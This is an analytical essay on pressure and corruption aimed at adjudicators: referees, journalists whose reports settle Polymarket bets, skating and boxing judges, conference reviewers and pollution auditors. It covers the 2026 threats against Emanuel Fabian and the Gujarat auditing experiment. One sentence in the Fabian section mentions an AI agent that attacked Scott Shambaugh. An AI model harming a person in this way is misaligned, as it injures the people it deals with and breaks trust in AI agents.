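Studies disagree more about match results, which matter more than cards. Bryson and colleagues found that home teams won 43.8% of matches before the shutdown and 41.2% after it, but the difference was no longer significant once they allowed for the teams and referees involved. *The cauldron has cooled down*, a review of 26 studies, counted six that found no change in home advantage, two a slight reduction, eight a reduction, ten a strong reduction and none an increase. These 26 studies are not independent, because many of them use data from the same few months of football.

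Part of the dispute is about precision. Using ten seasons of data, Wunderlich and colleagues estimated that the home team's lead fell from 0.33 goals to 0.22 without a crowd. They call the drop non-significant, and by the usual standard it narrowly is. But their standard error implies a range from no drop to a loss of about two thirds of the home advantage, so their result doesn't contradict a study that reports a strong reduction.

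Even if the crowd does produce a good part of the home advantage, it may not do so through the referees. The home team's lead in shots fell by more than half in empty stadiums, which suggests that the players performed differently. Bryson's team argued that because scorelines hardly changed, players must have performed much as before, so the change in cards must have come from the referees. The figures on shots weaken that argument. A team that attacks less may also draw fewer fouls from its opponents.

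German amateur teams, which play in front of almost nobody, also do better at home, so something other than spectators must be helping them. The most likely explanation is that crowds sway referees a little, mainly in close decisions, and that this accounts for a small part of the home advantage. The referee probably doesn't notice this influence, whereas a bribed referee knows what he has agreed to, and an investigator can look for the money.

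### Threats after the final whistle

On 23 February 2005 the Swedish referee Anders Frisk sent off Chelsea's striker Didier Drogba in a Champions League match that Barcelona won 2–1 at home. Chelsea's manager, José Mourinho, accused Frisk of meeting Barcelona's coach in the referee's dressing room at half-time. Frisk and his family then received death threats, and he retired on 12 March, aged 42. A few months earlier he had abandoned a match in Rome at half-time after an object thrown from the crowd cut his head.

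UEFA later fined Chelsea and Mourinho over the accusation and banned Mourinho for two matches, but Frisk had already retired. The threats couldn't have changed his decision, because he had already made it, and Chelsea had won the return match and advanced before he retired. Most of the people who sent the threats were probably just angry. But such threats can still influence other referees who read about them.

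There is no sign that Mourinho wanted anyone to threaten Frisk, but a manager with a large following can prompt threats without wanting them. If a million supporters hear an accusation and one in 100,000 sends a death threat, the referee gets ten. The club can sincerely condemn every threat and still benefit if the next referee is more careful with its players.

In January 2025 the English referee Michael Oliver sent off Arsenal's Myles Lewis-Skelly in a match at Wolverhampton, and police investigated threats against Oliver and his family. Arsenal appealed, and a Football Association panel overturned the red card a few days later. The complaint was sound, but the threats played no part in correcting the decision.

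In December 2023, Faruk Koca, president of the Turkish football club Ankaragücü, walked onto the pitch after a late equaliser and punched the referee, Halil Umut Meler, in the face. The federation suspended the league, and a court later sentenced Koca to more than three and a half years in prison. Meler later refereed at the 2024 European Championship. He had advantages that many adjudicators lack, including television footage of the attack and a federation that could suspend the whole league on his behalf.

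### How a news report becomes a ruling

A *prediction market* sells shares in the possible answers to a question, such as whether an army will take a town by Saturday. Each share pays one dollar if its answer is right and nothing if it is wrong, so a price of 20 cents implies roughly a 20% chance. Somebody then has to decide which answer was right, usually by checking the *resolution source* named in the contract, which can be a report, dataset or official statement.

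On Polymarket, one of the largest of these markets, traders can challenge a proposed result. The company then refers the dispute to UMA, a system in which holders of a cryptocurrency token vote over 48 to 72 hours, according to CTech. Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens staked on it. The voters did not witness the event, so they rely on the source the contract names or on published reports.

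A good source for settling a bet is public, prompt and independent of the traders, so the people who produce it may never have heard of the bet. They can include war correspondents, cartographers and people who maintain thermometers. Polymarket has also run bets on which company has the best AI model and settled them by the Chatbot Arena rankings, which gives gamblers as well as developers an interest in those rankings.

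### The missile near Beit Shemesh

Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of The Times of Israel, became an adjudicator in this way in March 2026. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket* (Fabian, 2026) gives the fullest account. On 10 March, during the war with Iran, a large explosion shook Beit Shemesh, a city near Jerusalem. Citing rescue services and a video of the blast, Fabian reported in a minor item on his paper's live blog that a missile had hit open ground and injured nobody.

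Polymarket was running a bet called "Iran strikes Israel on…?", with a separate market for each date. A missile strike on Israeli soil counted as a "Yes", but an intercepted missile didn't, even if it landed in Israel and caused damage. Anyone who had bet on "No" for 10 March therefore needed the object in the forest to be debris from an interception, but Fabian had written that it was a missile.

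Bettors on "No" had some grounds for disputing the strike. The Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) explains that the Israeli military's daily report mentioned no missile strikes on 10 March, and that "No" would win if nobody could confirm one within 48 hours. Fabian was confident that a warhead had exploded, given the size of the blast and what the military had told him verbally. But he said that he wouldn't normally follow up such a small incident. His report was accurate enough for its readers, who had no reason to care exactly what had fallen on some trees.

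The first message, that same Tuesday, was polite. A man calling himself Aviv wrote that the municipality and the ambulance service had corrected their reports, and asked Fabian to update his report or say if he had better information. A reporter should welcome that kind of offer of evidence. Fabian replied that a fragment doesn't normally explode with hundreds of kilograms of explosive.

On Wednesday "Daniel" asked for the same change and promised that Fabian would gain a good source. He wrote again that night and on Thursday morning, each time asking for the correction as soon as possible. Then a screenshot began to circulate of a fabricated reply in which Fabian thanked Daniel and promised to fix the article. This deception was probably aimed at other traders or the voters, since a convincing forgery could help the "No" side even if Fabian never changed the article.

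An acquaintance asked a colleague of Fabian's at another news outlet to get the report changed. When the colleague challenged him, the acquaintance admitted that he had bet on Polymarket, then offered a share of his winnings if the colleague could persuade Fabian.

The death threats began shortly after midnight on Sunday 15 March. A man calling himself Haim gave Fabian until one o'clock to correct the report. He wrote that if Fabian made him and his associates lose $900,000, "we will invest no less than that to finish you". The alternative was to "end this with money in your pocket". Haim mentioned Fabian's neighbourhood, parents and siblings, and counted down the minutes through the day. One message read, "You are the only one responsible for your life." Someone posing as a lawyer also phoned.

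Haim offered a bribe, without naming a sum, and made a threat in the same message. Dal Bó and colleagues modelled this choice between silver and lead.

Fabian considered giving in. He told the Post he had thought, "Do I just change it? Because it doesn't really matter." He decided against it because he thought people who had once made money this way would come back and ask for other changes. He went to the police and published his own account, as Scott Shambaugh had done after an AI agent attacked him. Haim was still sending messages early on Monday, while Fabian was running to a bomb shelter.

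Polymarket condemned the threats on Monday and said that attempts to pressure journalists undermine the markets. In a later post it said it had banned the accounts of everyone involved and would pass their details to the authorities. It didn't answer The Times of Israel's questions about whether it could help identify suspects or prevent such threats, or whether it knew of earlier ones.

### How much money was at stake

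Published figures for the sum wagered differ widely. Fabian writes that people had bet more than $14 million on the market for 10 March. The Washington Post analysed trading data and found about $200,000 at stake when that day ended and another $7 million in bets afterwards. Neither account explains the difference, which may come from counting methods, since a trading total can count the same money each time it changes hands.

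The sources agree that nearly all the betting came after the event. Bloomberg's *Missile Dispute, Reporter Threats Expose Prediction Market Risk* (2026) puts the share at more than 90%, and the Post's figures imply about 97%. These traders were betting on how the voters would settle the dispute. One stood to win $1.6 million on "Yes", and two others about $400,000 each on "No". Nobody has confirmed Haim's figure of $900,000.

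Pressure is much more attractive when betting stays open after the event. A gambler who fixes a football match has to risk his money before the result is known. On Polymarket, people could buy shares after learning which sentence in a news report would settle the bet and who had written it. Polyguana's *Will Iran strike Israel on March 10?* (2026), a page that tracks the market, shows that "Yes" stood at 99.75% while the dispute was still open. At that price a "No" share costs a quarter of a cent. A stake of $1,000 would pay $400,000, if enough shares were on sale, and getting the reporter to change the story might be the easiest way to win it.

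Changing the article wouldn't have guaranteed a "No", because the voters could have relied on the video or on other reports. But even if a correction raised the chance of a "No" by only ten percentage points, it would have been worth $90,000 to somebody with $900,000 depending on the result.

### No consent, no fee and no protection

A football referee agrees to the job and knows who will want to influence him. He is paid, works with colleagues, and has a federation that can fine a club or ban its manager. Fabian had not agreed to decide a bet, and he learned of it only when he looked up the accounts of people who kept questioning him. His newspaper supported him but had no authority over the gamblers. Polymarket had some authority over them, and its main sanction was to close their accounts.

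He couldn't have stepped aside either. A referee with a conflict of interest can ask for another match, but the reporter's article was already online when he found out that bets depended on it. The gamblers knew whom to look for because his name was on the article. Leaving it unsigned would have made him harder to find, but would also have kept readers from knowing whom they were trusting.

A false correction would also have been hard to detect, because news sites amend their live blogs all day and a change from "missile" to "missile fragments" would have looked like careful editing. Fabian worries that another journalist might accept a share of the winnings. Even without a bribe, a journalist could bet on a question that their own reporting would settle, much as the basketball referee Tim Donaghy bet on games he officiated.

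### An altered map and a warm thermometer

A few months earlier, somebody had directly changed a source used to settle bets. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington, publishes an interactive map of the fighting in Ukraine. Polymarket's *Will Russia capture Myrnohard by November 15* (2025) would pay people who bet "Yes" if the map showed any part of one road intersection in red by the end of that day. A later loss of the intersection would not change the result, so a mistaken patch of red had to last only until the market settled.

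The red patch appeared on the map, "Yes" won, and the patch was gone by the following morning. Ukrainian troops were still fighting for the town. Traders had put $1.3 million into the market, and some long-shot bets could return a profit of up to 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. The institute's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) called the edit unauthorised and dated it to the night of 15–16 November, Washington time. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts it earlier, on the morning of the 15th.

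ISW then removed a researcher's name from its website. A source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired him, but ISW hasn't confirmed this. Nobody has shown that he had a bet or took money from someone who did. If he acted on his own behalf, the case involved tampering with a record but no pressure on anyone. Some traders also point to an October map that showed a Russian advance in Kupiansk just before another market closed, though rival maps showed none. This is weak evidence, because front lines are uncertain and people who lose bets readily suspect cheating.

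People can tamper with a thermometer whose readings settle bets. On 6 and 15 April 2026, the weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris recorded sudden evening jumps in temperature. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader had bet $119 that the temperature on the 15th would pass about 18°C and made a profit of $21,398. The bet was 20 times the trader's usual stake. No other station in the area recorded the jump.

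France's weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint with the airport police. It told DL News that it had acted on sensor data and physical findings about one of its instruments. Betting on each of the two days was more than double the usual volume for Paris temperatures that month, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Forum users suspected that someone had used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. No culprit had been named when these reports appeared, and the winning trader had deleted their account.

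### Votes that settle disputes

Replacing a single source with a vote spreads the decision among more people, but on Polymarket voters with more tokens have more say. Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* explains that the side with more tokens wins and that its voters receive a share of the losing side's tokens. This payment is meant to encourage truthful voting, but it rewards anyone who votes with the majority. A voter who is sure the answer is "No" but expects most tokens to go to "Yes" does better by voting "Yes".

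A few large holders can therefore decide a vote, both directly and by leading smaller voters to follow them. Nothing in the system as Ynet describes it would stop a holder from betting on the same question. The Next Web's *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* adds that trading continues during the vote, and contrasts the vote with the professional committees that traditional futures exchanges employ to settle disputes.

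That market asked whether the United States and Iran had reached a permanent peace deal by a deadline in June 2026. The voters chose "Yes", and some losing bettors threatened to sue, arguing that nobody had signed a final agreement until 17 June, after the deadline. The bettors may have a valid argument about the wording, but the contract was vague, and the voters' unpopular reading of it doesn't prove that anybody bought the vote.

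### Rule changes since

Polymarket switched from the sensor at Charles de Gaulle to one at Paris–Le Bourget Airport. This helps only if Le Bourget's thermometer is harder to reach. Comparing several stations would be safer, because a person with a hairdryer can warm only one sensor at a time.

ISW now puts a note on its map while staff are making changes, and another when the day's version is final. A bet that depended only on the final version would be harder to win with a brief edit. But ISW told 404 Media that it objects to any use of its maps for betting and "emphatically" does not consent. DeepState, a Ukrainian group with its own map of the war, has complained too, saying that a mapping tool for Polymarket's users took its data improperly, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian war-tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025).

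Polymarket has also promised to monitor its traders more closely (ABC News, 2026, *After soldier allegedly wins $400,000 betting on Maduro's capture*). By August it had referred dozens of them to the US Justice Department (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*). In the best-known prosecution, a soldier is accused of insider trading for betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with advance knowledge of it. Monitoring can catch insider trading because a large, well-timed bet looks odd. It is less likely to catch someone who makes an ordinary bet and threatens a reporter after starting to lose.

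Banning such bets would remove the motive for the threats. On 17 March 2026, the day after Fabian's story came out, Senator Chris Murphy and Representative Greg Casar introduced the BETS OFF Act, which would ban betting on sensitive government operations and crack down on offshore platforms. The offshore provision matters because the Paris bet took place on Polymarket's unregulated overseas exchange.

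Markets could also be required to get a source's consent before naming it in a contract. An institute that agreed could charge a fee, restrict who may edit the map and forbid its staff to bet. But this requirement would have done little for Fabian, because the rules he quotes don't name him or his newspaper, and voters deciding what fell on a forest will read whichever reporter wrote about it.

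## Vote trading on judging panels and the effect of hiding judges' names

Dividing a verdict among several judges should protect it from bribes paid in money. In the earlier model of bribery, an outsider who could sway only one vote of many would not offer enough to tempt any judge. But judges who repeatedly serve together can also trade votes, which requires little sacrifice and leaves no money to trace.

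### The French judge at Salt Lake City

On 11 February 2002, nine judges at the Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City chose between two pairs of figure skaters. The Russians, Elena Berezhnaya and Anton Sikharulidze, had made a visible mistake on a jump, while the Canadians, Jamie Salé and David Pelletier, had skated cleanly. Five judges chose the Russians and four chose the Canadians. The majority decided the result, so one changed vote would have reversed it.

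Within days the French judge, Marie-Reine Le Gougne, said France's skating federation had pushed her to favour the Russians. In return, a French couple was supposed to get help in the ice dancing, according to EBSCO's *French Judge Admits Favoring Russian Figure Skaters in Winter Olympics*. She later withdrew this account and said she had voted for the pair she thought better. Didier Gailhaguet, the federation's president, denied pressuring her.

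The International Skating Union (ISU), the sport's governing body, suspended Le Gougne for misconduct within days. The official Olympic history, *About the Games (Salt Lake City 2002)*, records that the International Olympic Committee then awarded a second gold medal to the Canadians. The Russians kept theirs. The ISU later banned both Le Gougne and Gailhaguet for three years. The French dancers won their event, but they were among the favourites, so their victory is weak evidence that anyone kept a bargain.

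A trade like the alleged one is attractive because each side gives up a vote in an event where it has little to gain. It is also hard to prove. At the 1998 Olympics in Nagano, Canadian judge Jean Senft believed that other judges had agreed to keep a Canadian ice dancing couple off the podium. She secretly taped Ukrainian judge Yuri Balkov asking her to vote for the Ukrainian skaters in return for his support for the Canadians.

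The ISU suspended Balkov for a year and Senft, the whistle-blower, for six months. Time noted that Senft's suspension would hardly encourage other whistle-blowers. By 2002 Balkov was back on the Olympic ice dancing panel, according to Sports Illustrated's *Thorny Issue* (2002).

### How the new scoring system worked

The ISU's members adopted a new scoring system in 2004, with 43 of 54 votes. It replaced marks out of 6.0, which had served mainly to rank the skaters. A separate technical panel now identifies each jump, spin and lift, each of which has a fixed base value. The judges mark how well the skaters performed each element and give further marks for broader qualities, such as skating skill. A computer converts all this into points.

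The system had three defences against dishonest judging. First, twelve judges marked the performance, but a computer picked nine at random and ignored the other three. Second, for each element, it discarded the highest and lowest of the nine marks and averaged the rest, which is called *trimming*. Third, the ISU published the marks without saying which judge had given which. Sportcal reported that the ISU did this at senior championships and Grand Prix events to reduce the risk of outside influence on judges.

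Trimming works well against one biased judge. Suppose seven judges honestly give a skater 7.8, 7.9, 8.0, 8.0, 8.0, 8.1 and 8.2. Now suppose one of the judges who gave 8.0 gives 9.5 instead, and then a second does the same.

| Panel | Plain average | Average after trimming |
|---|---|---|
| All honest | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| One judge gives 9.5 | 8.21 | 8.04 |
| Two judges give 9.5 | 8.43 | 8.34 |

Dropping the highest and lowest scores removes most of the effect of one inflated score, but if two judges inflate their scores, one of those scores still counts. The two judges could also choose scores that wouldn't look odd on their own. If both gave the skater 8.2, the same score as an honest judge, the trimmed average would rise to 8.08. If they gave an equally good rival 7.8, the rival's average would fall to 7.92. That gap of 0.16 could decide a close contest.

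Random selection makes a corrupt vote less reliable. When nine of twelve scores count, a dishonest judge's score has a 75% chance of being included, and two colluding judges have a 55% chance that both of their scores will be. But the computer is just as likely to exclude an honest judge's score. The statistician John Emerson found that more than half of the possible selections would have placed one skater, Sarah Meier, lower than she finished. He argued in Scientific American's *Figure Skating Scoring Found to Leave Too Much to Chance* that all twelve scores should count. The ISU later dropped the random selection.

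### Whether trimming changes how judges vote

Trimming extreme scores might also make judges more honest, since a judge whose score is always discarded looks biased. But a biased judge still gains a little by giving an extremely high score, because it is discarded in place of another judge's high score, which stays in the average.

Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, tested this on freeski halfpipe, where skiers perform tricks and judges score each run from 0 to 100. Until the 2018/19 season, five judges scored each run and all five scores counted. The skiing federation then switched to six, or occasionally seven, judges and began discarding the highest and lowest scores. The researchers collected 29,383 scores from before and after the change and compared each judge's score for a compatriot with the other judges' scores for the same run.

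Before trimming, judges gave compatriots 0.365 points more than their colleagues did. After trimming, the difference was 0.125 points, too small to distinguish from zero. An unbiased judge on a panel of five would give the highest score 20% of the time, but judges gave it to compatriots in about 28% of runs. With trimming and six judges, an unbiased judge would do so 16.7% of the time, but the actual shares were 19.4% for men and 21.2% for women.

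The drop of 0.24 points was not statistically significant, so the overall evidence that trimming reduced bias is only moderate. The reduction was clearest in the men's finals, where the bias fell from 0.635 points to 0.105. In the women's finals it hardly changed, from 0.477 to 0.468, though with so few runs either figure could be quite inaccurate. Krumer and colleagues calculate that enlarging the panel could explain at most a 20% reduction, far less than the 66% they found. But the federation also introduced an automatic alert for unusually large gaps between scores a season later, which may have restrained judges.

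Freeski judges' names were public, and the results showed which scores the computer had struck out. If the judges became fairer because they feared for their reputations, the same rule would have less effect on an anonymous panel, where outsiders don't know whose scores were struck out.

### What happened after skating hid the names

Eric Zitzewitz, an economist at Dartmouth, studied skating panels before and after the reform. When each judge's marks were public, he could measure national bias by comparing a judge's marks for a compatriot with the other judges' marks for the same performance. To look for vote trading, he checked whether the other judges also gave higher marks to skaters who had a compatriot on the panel.

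He made the same comparisons for ski jumping, where judges mark style. Judges in both sports favoured their compatriots. In ski jumping, the other judges marked those athletes slightly lower, which partly cancelled the bias. In figure skating, the other judges tended to mark such athletes higher too, as one would expect if judges were trading votes or voting in blocs.

The difference may come from how judges are chosen (Zitzewitz 2014, *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*). The international federation picks ski jumping's Olympic judges, and the more biased ones were less likely to go, whereas national federations picked skating's judges and bias made selection more likely, so a skating judge who helped her country's athletes also helped her own career.

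Zitzewitz also thought that skating's old rules may have encouraged vote trading by giving too little weight to judges who disagreed with the majority. A judge who can't help a compatriot alone has a reason to look for another judge to trade votes with, as the two judges who gave 9.5 would have had.

After the ISU hid which judge had given which mark, outsiders could no longer compare a judge's marks for compatriots with her colleagues' marks for the same skaters. But the list of judges on each panel was still public, so Zitzewitz could compare skaters' results at competitions with and without a compatriot on the panel. The difference, which combines the compatriot's own favouritism with any votes she obtained from colleagues, increased slightly after the reform.

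That doesn't prove secrecy made judges less honest, because the ISU changed the whole scoring system at the same time. The measure also combines favouritism with vote trading, so it can't show whether favouritism rose while trading fell. But the ISU hid the names to disrupt deals between judges, and skaters with a compatriot on the panel kept at least as large an advantage as before.

### The return to named scores

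In 2014 the United States, Greece and Russia proposed ending anonymity. A majority voted in favour, but the proposal failed because the ISU requires a two-thirds majority, according to Infobae's *ISU upholds election changes* (2021). It passed in June 2016. The outgoing president, Ottavio Cinquanta, opposed it because he feared that collusion would return, Associated Press' *Jan Dijkema elected president of International Skating Union* reports. Didier Gailhaguet stood in that week's election to replace him but withdrew after the first round.

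At the 2026 Olympics in Milan, Laurence Fournier Beaudry and Guillaume Cizeron of France beat the Americans Madison Chock and Evan Bates to the ice dance gold by 1.43 points (Michigan Public, 2026). In the free dance, the second of the event's two parts, the French couple scored 135.64 and the Americans 134.67 (ISU, *Ice Dance* results). Because the scores carried judges' names, people could see that the French judge, Jezabel Dabouis, had preferred the French couple by nearly eight points in that part. Newsday (2026) reported that the Americans would have won without her scores.

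The ISU said it had full confidence in the scores and that some variation between judges was normal. An eight-point gap isn't proof of dishonesty, since a judge can sincerely love one performance. But the case shows a weakness in trimming. Because trimming works on one mark at a time, a judge who is slightly generous on every element can build up a large lead without often giving the highest mark.

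Because the judges' names were published, anyone could see that the gap came from a French judge, and critics could test her influence by recalculating the result. Publishing the names did not prevent the gap, however. Four months later, the company Maelstrom presented its statistical analysis of judging to the ISU's congress (ISU, 2026).

### How boxing officials filled a panel

Olympic boxing in Rio de Janeiro in 2016 also used a panel and a random draw. Five judges scored each bout, and the draw decided which three scores counted. In 2021 the sport's governing body, AIBA, hired the Canadian law professor Richard McLaren to investigate, and he concluded that officials had manipulated bouts by controlling who sat on the panel.

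AIBA's rules divided the power to select referees and judges and assign them to bouts among several commissions. According to the McLaren Independent AIBA Investigation's *Independent Investigation of the AIBA Boxing Competitions* (2021), the executive director took over that power with the president's approval. He chose the referees and judges for the Rio Olympics and kept the list secret even from the commission that should have helped select them. He also chose a supervisor who rarely objected and the members of the Draw Commission, which assigned officials to bouts.

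The qualifying tournaments served to remove honest judges. After one witness refused to score as instructed at a tournament in Bulgaria, several colleagues got a key to the witness's hotel room, came in drunk at night and warned that things would not work out well. The witness told a member of AIBA's executive committee, but there is no sign that anyone investigated. Another judge reported being given a mobile phone and got no appointments to the qualifiers or to Rio. Judges who cooperated could expect more travel and prestige, which mattered a lot to people with modest day jobs.

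Pat Fiacco, the supervisor at a qualifier in Doha, removed some judges from bouts to keep the panels neutral, then saw the same judges officiating anyway. A colleague told him that the executive director had overruled him. Fiacco withdrew from his post at Rio. Ted Tanner, one of three members of the Draw Commission in Rio, objected to the officials proposed for the heavyweight final, in which Russia's Evgeny Tishchenko beat Vasiliy Levit of Kazakhstan. The other two members outvoted him, and the supervisor didn't intervene.

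Control over assignments makes a corrupt minority far more dangerous. If six of 36 judges are corrupt and a computer randomly picks three of the 36 to have their scores count, at least two of the three will be corrupt about 7% of the time. But if an official first fills a five-judge panel with corrupt judges, any three the computer picks from it will be corrupt. Tanner thought Rio was much worse than this example, with 18 of its 36 referees and judges cheating and nine incompetent.

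Tanner's figures are one man's impression, and the evidence about particular bouts is weaker than the evidence for the system. Infobae's *McLaren report finds boxing bouts at Rio 2016 were fixed* (2021) reports that McLaren counted about 11 suspicious bouts but did not know how many were corrupt. Many of his witnesses were anonymous, and some had a grievance because they had lost appointments. AIBA's new leaders, who were paying for the inquiry, also had an interest in blaming the old ones. Still, several witnesses described the same pressure at different tournaments, and internal emails confirm that AIBA kept two assignment officials after their national federations had asked it not to use them.

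AIBA often changed its scoring and appointment rules before Rio, but McLaren found that the changes did little good because senior officials ignored the rules. A follow-up, McLaren Global Sports Solutions' *Independent Boxing Investigation Reveals Bout Manipulation Continued After the Rio Olympics* (2021), found that removing some of those involved had not ended the manipulation either.

### The OpenReview leak

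The best recent evidence for keeping judges' names secret comes from academic publishing. AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, where anonymous reviewers score each paper and an *area chair* weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. Many conferences run this process on the website OpenReview.

On 27 November 2025, the organisers of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) learned of a flaw in OpenReview that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but somebody had already collected the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, 45% of the total, and was circulating them. The next morning, a commenter posted reviewers' names publicly on 600 papers.

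ICLR reported attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers. It also found that third parties had harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. These people acted quickly, though only a paper at an academic conference was at stake. ICLR later wrote in a retrospective that some reviewers felt pressured to change their scores. The organisers did not publish the number of threats or the sums offered, so outsiders cannot tell how common the threats and bribes were.

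The flaw had been exploitable for about three weeks, since the start of the period when authors answer their reviews. ICLR therefore froze the discussion, restored every score to its value before that period and gave each paper a new area chair, whose name the leak had not revealed. Restoring the scores also erased honest changes of mind, so the new chairs had to judge where each discussion would have led. The organisers banned members of the ICLR community who had broken the rules, and rejected their papers. They found that reviewers' opinions translated into acceptances much as in earlier years. This is reassuring about the general pattern, but it doesn't show whether any particular decision was fair.

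The leak did very little damage at ACL Rolling Review, another publication system that used OpenReview. Nearly all its reviews were already final, so only a few late ones could have come under pressure, according to its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025). The gamblers who threatened Emanuel Fabian likewise acted before the bet was settled.

Anonymity has drawbacks in peer review too. Investigations at several AI conferences in 2024 and 2025 found 94 reviewer and senior reviewer profiles that involved fake identities. Such a profile can let a dishonest researcher review his own paper, and researchers with competing papers cannot notice because reviewers' names are hidden from them.

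### Whom the secrecy keeps out

Skating published the list of judges but hid each one's marks. Anyone who wanted to bribe a judge therefore knew whom to approach, and the secrecy only made it harder to check afterwards that the judge had marked as agreed. ICLR published the reviews but hid who wrote them, so a would-be briber did not know whom to approach until the reviewers' names leaked.

Secrecy therefore protects judges much better from strangers than from people who already know them. A skating federation nominated its own judge and could ask her how she had voted. Two judges who trusted each other could trade votes without proof that either had kept the deal. Secrecy also kept journalists, economists and losing skaters from finding the pattern of traded votes.

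The earlier bribery model can illustrate this trade-off with its invented case, in which no deal was possible when the chance of detection was 20%. If hiding names halves that chance to 10%, a deal becomes possible unless secrecy also cuts the effect of pressure on the verdict from 0.4 to below about 0.27. Secrecy works against a stranger who can't find the judge, because the effect falls to almost nothing. But the effect may hardly fall for a federation that chose the judge, in which case secrecy makes corruption safer by lowering the chance of detection.

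Organisers can keep a full record of who gave which score and let independent analysts study it, while showing only the scores to people with a stake in the result. They could also publish the names once a verdict is final, when pressure can no longer change it, but judges could still face retaliation. The threats that drove the referee Anders Frisk out of football came after the match, and a federation that learns months later how its judge voted can still decline to select her next season.

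## Which refereeing and auditing reforms have worked

In the bribery model, a deal is possible when p < qG / (F + W + S), so a reform can target any of these quantities.

| What the reform changes | Examples |
|---|---|
| Gain from a favourable verdict (G) | Limits on what people may bet on |
| Chance that pressure works (q) | Random assignment of judges, trimming of extreme scores, video review |
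| Chance of detection (p) | Repeat checks, monitoring of betting markets, hotlines |
| What the two sides stand to lose (F, W and S) | Prison sentences, bans, higher pay |

Few sports have measured whether their reforms reduced corruption. The strongest evidence comes from audits of industrial pollution, because economists could compare what auditors reported with what factories released.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

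Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit yearly environmental audits. Under the original rules, each factory chose and paid its auditor. Auditors could lose their certificates for false reports and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, but hardly anyone checked what they wrote. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while taking all the required measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors can't have been taking them all.

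*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that the researchers designed with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the rest kept the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter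 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

With a 20% chance of a repeat check at each plant, an auditor who invented readings at five plants would have had a 67% chance of at least one repeat check, if the checks were independent.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made repeat checks at some plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' figures also clustered just under the limit, where a plant would pass without its reading looking suspiciously low.

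| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules lowered that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as the particle readings show.

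Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. Missing reports are a more serious worry, since roughly 30% of plants in each group submitted no audit in a given year. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for the kinds of plant that failed to report, the drop shrank from 23 points to 19, still a reduction of about two thirds.

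### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, puts the reduction at 28%.

The plants that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest, and the clearest improvement was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly above it had little to fear from an honest report. The average fall in pollution also depends on a few extremely dirty plants. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts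 the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

An accurate verdict therefore reduced pollution mainly where somebody was likely to act on it. Similarly, giving a referees' committee good evidence against one of its own achieves little if the committee does not act on it.

### Which part of the package mattered

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. But the timing gives some clues. At those plants, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, with no such jump at the other plants. More tentative evidence suggests that auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a college rechecked their work there.

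The higher fee alone probably wasn't enough. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping it, while the average fee rose by 21,000. An auditor who cared only about profit and feared no checks would have taken the extra money and kept inventing figures.

Random assignment stops a company from punishing an auditor by withholding future fees, a form of pressure that the bribery model leaves out. An auditor who stood to lose 3 million in future fees by writing a harsh report would lose none of it if the company had no say in next year's appointment. The company could still offer a bribe, so the repeat checks matter too.

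More inspections alone seem to be a poor substitute. In a companion study, the regulator had to inspect and threaten many additional plants to get a few to clean up, according to the team's summary on Grantome, a database of research grants.

It is unsurprising that independent auditors did better in the trial than auditors whom the factory picks and pays, but the size of the difference and the fall in pollution were much harder to guess. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objects that nobody needed a long, expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better. He or she also argues that the old system was an unfairly weak comparison, and that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small building works. But companies choose and pay their own auditors in much of the world, and AI developers will do so under the White House Accord.

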